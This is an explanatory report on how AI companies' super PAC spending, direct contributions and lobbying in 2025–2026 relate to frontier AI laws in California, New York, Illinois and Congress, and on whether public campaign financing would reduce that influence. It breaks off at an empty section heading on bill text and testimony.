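# Would Public Campaign Financing Reduce the AI Industry's Influence on Frontier AI Legislation?

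## Campaign money, public financing and the AI bills at stake

Public campaign financing gives public money to candidates who opt in and accept conditions, such as lower limits on private donations. A number of American states, counties and cities run such programmes, mostly on the theory that candidates who can pay for a campaign without large donors will owe those donors less. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new test case for this theory. Since 2025, AI investors, executives and companies have spent heavily on elections and lobbying, while Congress and the state legislatures have been deciding how to regulate the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Whether public financing would reduce the industry's influence on those laws depends on how the industry's money reaches legislators, and American law treats some kinds of political money very differently from others.

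### Kinds of political money

A contribution goes directly to a candidate, a party or a political committee, and federal law caps it. An individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,300 per election in 2024 and can give up to $3,500 in the 2026 cycle, with the primary and general election counted separately. Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, though they can run a committee that collects capped gifts from employees. A single donor can give a party far more, up to $310,100 a year, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), a review from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for public financing. States set their own rules for state races, and Virginia has no limit on gifts to candidates.

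An independent expenditure pays for advertising or canvassing for or against a candidate without coordination with any candidate. The Supreme Court treats it as protected speech, so legislators cannot cap it. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. It must name its donors, which may include companies. Super PACs can therefore accept far larger donations than candidates can. Massoglia reports that in October 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn the legal maximum of $3,300 each. Three months later Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump.

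Politically active nonprofits are mostly "social welfare" groups under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They can also spend without limit on elections, as long as politics is not their main purpose, and they generally don't have to disclose their donors. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings list the group but not its donors. Election spending whose original donors are hidden from the public is called dark money. Massoglia estimates that it totaled $1.9 billion in the 2024 election. Outside spending is a broader term for all election spending by groups other than candidates and parties.

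Lobbying is separate from campaign spending. Companies pay their own staff or outside firms to make their case to legislators and their aides every year, regardless of who won the last election. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their spending each quarter but does not limit how much they spend.

### Three forms of public financing

Small-donor matching adds public money to small private donations at a fixed ratio. At 6 to 1, a $50 gift brings the candidate another $300. New York City has matched small gifts since the 1989 elections. New York State began matching them for legislative candidates in 2024 and opened its programme to candidates for governor and other statewide offices in 2026. Three Maryland counties (Anne Arundel, Baltimore and Prince George's) also had new programmes in effect that year.

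With vouchers, public money goes first to residents, who assign it to candidates of their choice. Seattle has used vouchers in city elections since 2017. It sends each eligible resident four $25 vouchers, so people with no money to spare for politics can still contribute to a campaign. Voters renewed the programme in August 2025 by 19 points.

A full public grant is a lump sum that pays for most of a campaign. To qualify, a candidate must show some public support by collecting a set number of small donations, $5 each in Arizona and Maine, and must then largely give up private fundraising. Arizona and Maine have offered these grants to state candidates since 2000, and Connecticut has since 2008.

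All this money goes to candidates, and none of these programmes restricts what anyone else spends. None of them covers congressional races either. The only federal programme is for presidential candidates, and major-party nominees stopped taking its general-election grant long ago.

### What the states have passed

Frontier AI legislation covers testing, disclosure, incident reporting, liability and release for the most capable general models. California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing involved, or 30% for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". It requires incident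 reports within 15 days and caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

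New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to the same template. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, which became law in March 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving a first offence at $1 million and later ones at $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some provisions remained tougher than California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new state office with power to write further rules, and a duty on large developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held company. However, the Act omits California's whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act defines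 catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

In both states, the weakening came after legislators had voted for something stronger. Whatever the governors' reasons, a programme that funds only legislative candidates has no influence at that stage. New York's programme now also covers candidates for governor.

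In 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt a frontier AI safety law, SB 315, which goes beyond the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Preemption and the federal bills

For much of the industry, the main goal has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the companies argue that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge. Opponents reply that overriding state laws with weak federal rules would leave frontier models with less oversight than they have now.

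Republicans first tried to block state AI regulation in 2025, with a moratorium in the budget bill. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the industry still needed Congress to override state laws.

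In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. In July the sponsors and two more members from each party introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill. A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with another override of state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By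 then, committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By early December the proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

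| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Status, December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Checks by independent verification organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Trahan released a summary on November 19; Obernolte has not signed on to the revision |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model; checks by independent organisations | Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
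| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Government evaluators inside the companies; government safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read that as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the rest would wait 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

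None of the three bills is law. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means Republican support. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but by December the administration had set a deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of current White House practice.

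### How money could shape these laws

AI companies disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national rulebook, gets most of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards, and the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports. OpenAI has endorsed using the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, while its president funds a campaign against state-by-state rules. A reform that took all AI money out of politics would cut off this funding to both networks, so it is not obvious that stricter laws would follow.

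Campaign money can influence legislation by changing who wins office. It helps some candidates run and causes others to lose, so the legislature has different views before anyone lobbies it. For a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate, though, an industry would have to change many seats.

Campaign money can also put pressure on sitting members, who may feel grateful to a donor or drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. The June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan shows why this pressure should be considered separately from money's effect on who wins. Groups tied to OpenAI's investors spent millions against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same Act and faced no comparable attack, so the spending did little to select a candidate with a different record on AI regulation. Molly White,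 a researcher and critic of the industry quoted by WYSU, thinks the spending was really aimed at other candidates who might come out for stricter rules. Bores says the spenders meant to frighten such people but instead found out how willing the public is to resist. Settling whether White or Bores is right would take evidence of what other politicians did afterwards, because the two candidates' records can't show whether the spending frightened anyone else.

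AI companies also have influence because they know more about their models than congressional staff do. Even a member who has never taken industry money needs someone to explain what a safety test can detect. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders". Anyone with the staff to respond with workable drafts has a say in the law without giving to a campaign.

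Public financing most directly affects who gets elected and what members owe their donors. It reduces members' fear of super PAC spending only to the extent that public money lets them answer the ads, and it does not change lobbying or members' reliance on industry expertise. Researchers could test its effects by comparing candidates who take public money with similar candidates in similar districts who do not, to see whether they win more often, vote on or sponsor bills an industry cares about differently, or draw on different sources of advice.

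The frontier AI laws offer almost no evidence on whether public financing reduces the industry's influence. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act seven months after the first elections under the state's matching programme, but California and Illinois passed their laws with no public financing for legislators. Arizona, Maine and Connecticut, which offer full grants, are not among the states with frontier laws listed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because there are so few states and they differ in so many other ways, the useful evidence has to come from how publicly funded candidates and legislators have behaved towards older industries.

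## Independent spending by AI groups in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). All of it was independent spending, and the groups took their method from the cryptocurrency industry.

### The crypto model

Fairshake is a super PAC network that crypto companies fund. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it raised a very large sum for the 2024 elections, punished candidates who opposed the regulations its funders preferred, and spent freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. It took credit for the defeat that year of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, calling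 being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career". In 2025 Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. The industry wanted the law, but so did President Trump, and it is hard to tell how many votes Fairshake changed.

Leading the Future is openly modeled on Fairshake and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of Molly White's online tracker of tech money in politics. Its lead committee funds two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican races.

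AI groups start by announcing a fund large enough to worry politicians before they spend any of it. Leading the Future's backers announced more than $100 million in August 2025, well over a year before the general election.

The group then looks for races where money has the most effect, mostly primaries. Most House seats are safe for one party, so the primary in effect decides who holds them, and many primary voters know little about the candidates. The blogger danieleth adds in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first money spent in a primary has the most effect because it makes a candidate's name known, while later money has to persuade voters who already know the candidates.

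Texas had many such openings in 2026, after several retirements and a new district map. By late February, American Mission had spent about $747,000 to support Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat, the Texas Tribune reported. That was nearly half of all the advertising money spent on his behalf in the primary, which he won. Leading the Future later pledged $1.5 million to three more candidates in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

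The advertisements seldom mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the two main networks tailored their messages to each party's voters. One Leading the Future advertisement told Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Another presented Gober to Texas Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". Polls show that voters in both parties distrust AI, so praising a candidate as friendly to the industry would probably hurt that candidate. The advertisements therefore focus on subjects that voters already care about. This allows the networks to reward or punish politicians for their positions on AI without asking voters to agree with the industry.

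Finally, other legislators take note of the spending. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that these strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If the signal works, a few well-publicised attacks can influence hundreds of members who never face one, at very little cost.

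Fairshake also protects its reputation by backing candidates who would win anyway. In 2026 it advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending small sums on near-certain winners rewards loyalty and raises the overall win rate, so that rate is almost useless as a measure of the spending's effect.

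### Leading the Future, Public First and Meta

Leading the Future's backers include Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, Stan reports. The network also has a dark-money nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs ads about legislation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

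Estimates of what the network has raised vary widely. In April 2026 it announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Koltai puts the money from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders at $125 million. In July, however, Citation Needed listed receipts of $75.8 million for the three super PACs.

The lower figure fits the network's bank balance better. Its last report before the election showed $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. If the network had received $125 million, it would have had to spend about $90 million to have that much left, and its known spending falls far short. Some of the larger totals may include gifts to the nonprofit or pledges that donors had not yet paid.

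Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in November 2025. Its central organisation, the dark-money nonprofit Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By mid-2026 the nonprofit claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

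Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, in two gifts of $20 million announced on February 12 and July 21, 2026. Both came with a condition. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said the money was exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. On those terms, none of the $40 million could pay for the network's campaign advertising.

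Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million from Anthropic's executives and staff to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These were personal gifts, so the company's condition did not apply to them. The nonprofit had sent the three super PACs $24.3 million by early November, according to Koltai's figures. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, most of whom are not publicly known. The condition also limits Anthropic's influence less than it may appear to, because a group that can pay for its education work with one donor's money can save more of its other donations for elections.

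The secrecy is awkward for Public First Action because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the super PAC, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

Leading the Future has had much more money ready to spend on elections than the other network. Its lead committee alone held $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its two arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The table shows what the networks' super PACs spent and had left on different dates.

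| Network | Spent on races | Cash left | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $24.7 million by July 2026; $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 | $34 million in its last report before the election; just over $20 million after it | Citation Needed; Bot Mutiny; Stan |
| Public First | $23.3 million by October 2026 | About $2.1 million at the end of June | Citation Needed; Axios |

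Meta has its own groups and has focused more on the states. A Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries in March 2026, including races for comptroller and the legislature, the Texas Tribune reported. Meta has data centre campuses in Texas, and legislators there plan to take up data centres in 2027. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put Meta's independent spending at $1.9 million by June 22. Leading the Future was active in the states too, sending $3 million to a Florida committee in the first quarter. These sums are small beside the congressional totals, but state campaigns cost less, and so far only states have passed frontier AI laws.

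### Safe seats and Delaware companies

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, by Sledge's count, but had put only $8.5 million into the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). By then, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. The Intercept's count stops before election day and leaves out smaller AI groups, which probably explains most of the gap between its figures and Stan's $79 million.

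Sledge's sources think the networks pulled back because they had misread the public. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". But safe seats might have been a sensible target anyway. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be to have "a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can stop a bill. Those allies would help the industry block new rules but not win preemption, which Congress would have to pass.

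Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, for services ranging from ad production to consulting. The arrangement hides who did the work, but it does not hide donors as dark money does, because the payments went to suppliers.

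In May 2026 the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big were breaking the law by routing nearly all their payments through shell companies. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and the commission lacks the quorum it needs to rule on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny. Without the names of a super PAC's suppliers, outsiders cannot check whether it employs the same consultant as a candidate, which is one sign of illegal coordination between them.

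### New York's 12th District

Together, the two networks put two-fifths of their primary spending into one race, for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, and its longtime congressman, Jerry Nadler, was leaving. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for the seat and the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores was soon campaigning on the network's opposition to him.

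Leading the Future had already spent more than $2.4 million on advertisements against Bores when the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint in May. Public First's support for him was nearly $470,000 by mid-April and then grew quickly. Between April and June, the nonprofit sent its Democratic super PAC nearly $10 million, and the bipartisan Public First PAC sent another $3.3 million. Congressional candidates cannot get public money, so Bores's help against the attacks had to come from private donors and the other AI camp.

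On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Neither AI network had spent heavily on Lasher's behalf, though the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put in $10 million. In a victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

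Press accounts give different totals for the race because they count Bores's supporters differently. All of them put the spending against Bores at about $8 million. Citation Needed counts $13.2 million in support from Jobs and Democracy, and adding the $8.1 million spent against him gives The Intercept's total of $21.3 million. Stan puts Public First's support at about $15 million, for a total of roughly $23 million. Rogelberg includes other pro-safety super PACs, for $19 million in support and a total of $27 million. On every count, most of the money supported Bores, so the $21.3 million is not the amount the industry spent to defeat a sponsor of AI regulation.

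Neither network got what it paid for. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, argued that Leading the Future's attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). That may be partly right, but Bores also received at least $13 million in friendly advertising, which would lift most little-known candidates. Bloomberg's money makes it even harder to tell what decided the race, and observers had expected Lasher to win anyway.

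### The November results

Leading the Future's record in the primaries was mixed. In Texas, Gober and two other Republicans whom American Mission backed won their nominations. In Illinois's Democratic primaries, also in March, the AI and crypto groups together "spent big and lost often" (Fortune, 2026).

The network did worse in the general election. The only competitive race where it spent heavily was in South Carolina, where it backed Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Stan, though White counted nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed the senator "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC of tech workers and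 activists who want stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, held the seat.

Other AI groups also backed losing candidates. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported Republicans who lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary for Alabama's 2nd District, but he lost in November. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th District, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", even though, as Stan notes, most Republicans whom either camp supported lost.

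The most quoted figures from the election combine crypto and AI spending. White reported that crypto and AI super PACs had together spent $250 million and that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that $74.7 million came from crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million in Ohio trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, a race Brown won. White's race-by-race figures add up to only about $7 million in losing money from AI groups, which had mostly stayed out of races they could have lost.

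### Whether the money still deters

Judged by who won, the spending achieved little in races where it might have made a difference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. There are also signs of a public backlash. On election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. However, Guardrails Alliance commissioned that poll. It also asked how people would react if they knew who was paying, and voters who see an advertisement about MAGA or the cost of living usually don't know that.

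The November losses are weaker evidence of a backlash than they look. Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans lost close races whether or not an AI group had helped them. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres shaped key races. But Rogelberg reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. Voters decided directly on data centres in the ballot measures, so those results are better evidence, but opposing a local data centre does not necessarily mean supporting safety audits of frontier models.

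The spending could still deter legislators, because deterrence depends on what they fear rather than on how many races a group wins. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center, told the Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends like this and "may be afraid of making them angry". Even a member who expects to win may drop an AI bill that few voters have heard of to avoid an expensive primary. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which would pay for many primaries on the scale of Gober's.

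Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the same newspaper that the groups choose candidates who already agree with them and do not try to change anyone's mind. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," Roberts said, adding that much would depend on which party controlled the House and which committees the new members joined. On this view, the money affects Congress only through the members it helps to elect, most of whom will be junior and, after November, in the minority. White, by contrast, thinks fear is the main source of Fairshake's leverage in Congress, but believes the Ohio result has badly weakened it.

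Public First has also changed what legislators should expect. Danieleth argued when it launched that politicians had always known AI companies could spend heavily against them, so a well-funded group on the other side was the bigger surprise. A fight between two large funds also draws voters' attention to AI, and most voters want more regulation. Bores's race partly fits this argument, since he sponsored a frontier AI law and drew $8 million in attacks and considerably more in support. Carson has promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

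A member who relies on that support is less exposed to OpenAI's investors but more dependent on donors connected to Anthropic and on others whose names are secret. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, had earlier received nearly $1 million in support from Public First's Republican arm. Maloy may well have held the same views without it, and Roberts would say the same of the candidates on the other side.

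Some evidence suggests that AI super PAC spending has not frightened politicians. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia made an issue of AI super PAC money and won the June contest for a state Senate seat. None of the three federal bills under consideration by December gives Leading the Future the preemption it wants. But this evidence comes from Fiefia and the sponsors of those bills, who spoke up. Any politicians who were deterred would be among those who kept quiet, and they are much harder to count.

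Better evidence should start to appear in 2027, once sponsors reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. Researchers could then compare how often members vulnerable to a well-funded primary challenge sign on again with how often secure members do, controlling for party and earlier positions on AI. If the spending deters support, vulnerable members should drop off more often. If it has no effect, the two groups should behave alike. If the backlash against it is strong, vulnerable members might be more likely to sign on again.

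State legislatures offer a similar test. Legislators planning to run for Congress have the most reason to think about what happened to Bores, so if the spending deters legislators, they should sponsor fewer frontier AI bills than colleagues who intend to stay in the state legislature. Neither comparison would detect bills that members privately decided not to write. To find those, researchers would need to interview legislators and their staff confidentially about the proposals they abandoned and the reasons they gave at the time.

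## Direct contributions and lobbying by AI companies

Besides funding super PACs, AI companies and their executives give money directly to candidates and lobby whichever candidates win office.

### Gifts to candidates

Under the 2026 limit, one donor can give each candidate up to $7,000 across the primary and general elections. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *McCutcheon v. FEC*, no law has limited the total that one person gives to all federal candidates. Giving the maximum to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $3 million, roughly what Meta spends on federal lobbying in seven weeks.

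Many companies run committees, usually called corporate PACs, that give to candidates. Google and Microsoft have had them for years, and Anthropic registered one in April 2026. A corporate PAC can collect up to $5,000 a year from each executive or other eligible employee. It can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a primary and general election together. By late February, Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent about 75 times that $10,000 limit on Chris Gober's primary in Texas.

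After giving to Senators Cruz and Blackburn in 2024, Sam Altman gave the legal maximum in 2025 to four more Republicans involved in AI policy, Massoglia reports. Brett Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee and backed the moratorium on state AI laws. Thom Tillis cast the only Senate vote to keep it. Mike Rounds belongs to the Senate's bipartisan AI working group, and Darin LaHood has championed policies against Chinese companies that compete with American AI firms.

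These gifts do not appear to have bought votes. Altman gave Cruz and Blackburn the same amount in the same month. Cruz led the push for the moratorium, while Blackburn sponsored the amendment that removed it, though Cruz eventually voted for the amendment too. Tillis voted against the amendment two days after announcing his retirement from the Senate, when he had no further campaign for a donor to support. A maximum contribution might help a donor get a conversation with a senator, but OpenAI's chief executive could probably get one without contributing.

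Hosting a fundraiser can bring a candidate more money than a single gift, because the host brings other donors. Altman reportedly hosted one focused on AI in March 2025 for Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who has introduced bills to regulate AI and has also promoted investment in it. If 30 guests at such an event each give $7,000, the candidate raises $210,000 and has reason to be grateful to the host, even though the host gave no more than anyone else. Campaigns must report large sums that registered lobbyists gather for them, but the rule does not cover a chief executive who is not a registered lobbyist, so the public would see only 30 separate gifts.

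Presidential inaugural committees can take gifts of any size, and no public financing programme covers inaugurations. According to Massoglia, Altman, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inaugural committee, and Microsoft gave $750,000.

Public financing affects direct gifts more than any other kind of AI money. Full grants rule out events like Warner's, and matching makes small donations worth more. But a winning House campaign usually costs a few million dollars, so a single executive's $7,000 covers well under 1%. Replacing such gifts would matter more for members who rely on many donors from the same industry, but AI executives have preferred to put their large sums into super PACs.

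### Registered lobbying

The table below shows how much four companies reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
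| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more in those six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One gives a higher second-quarter figure, $5.3 million, for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two counts probably differ in which subsidiaries or outside firms they include.

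Spending rose again in the summer. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight [POGO], 2026). POGO appears to count more spending than Issue One does. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The upward trend is clear, but the $7.5 million isn't comparable with Issue One's figures.

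Issue One found that 11 large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying between January and June 2026, 10% more than in the same months of 2025. At that rate they will spend about $84 million that year, slightly more than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Four years earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists.

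Other industries lobby on AI too. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on the subject at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. Some of their clients, such as music-industry groups that want copyright protection, opposed AI companies.

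Companies report the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so it is unknown how much of this money went towards influencing frontier AI legislation. Meta's list for the second quarter included online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency. OpenAI's included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, but also on export controls, military procurement and AI in health care. The $41.8 million is therefore an upper limit on what these companies and groups reported spending on frontier bills, and the true amount could be much smaller.

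AI companies also direct much of their lobbying at officials who never run for office. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, the company's models went offline and a rush to negotiate followed. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met that quarter with officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, as well as members of Congress. Public financing of congressional campaigns would not affect the meetings with executive branch officials.

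AI companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes an effort worth nearly $10.5 million to keep the chip industry free to sell to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Nvidia's own quarterly lobbying total therefore understates its reach.

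### Bill text, testimony and former officials

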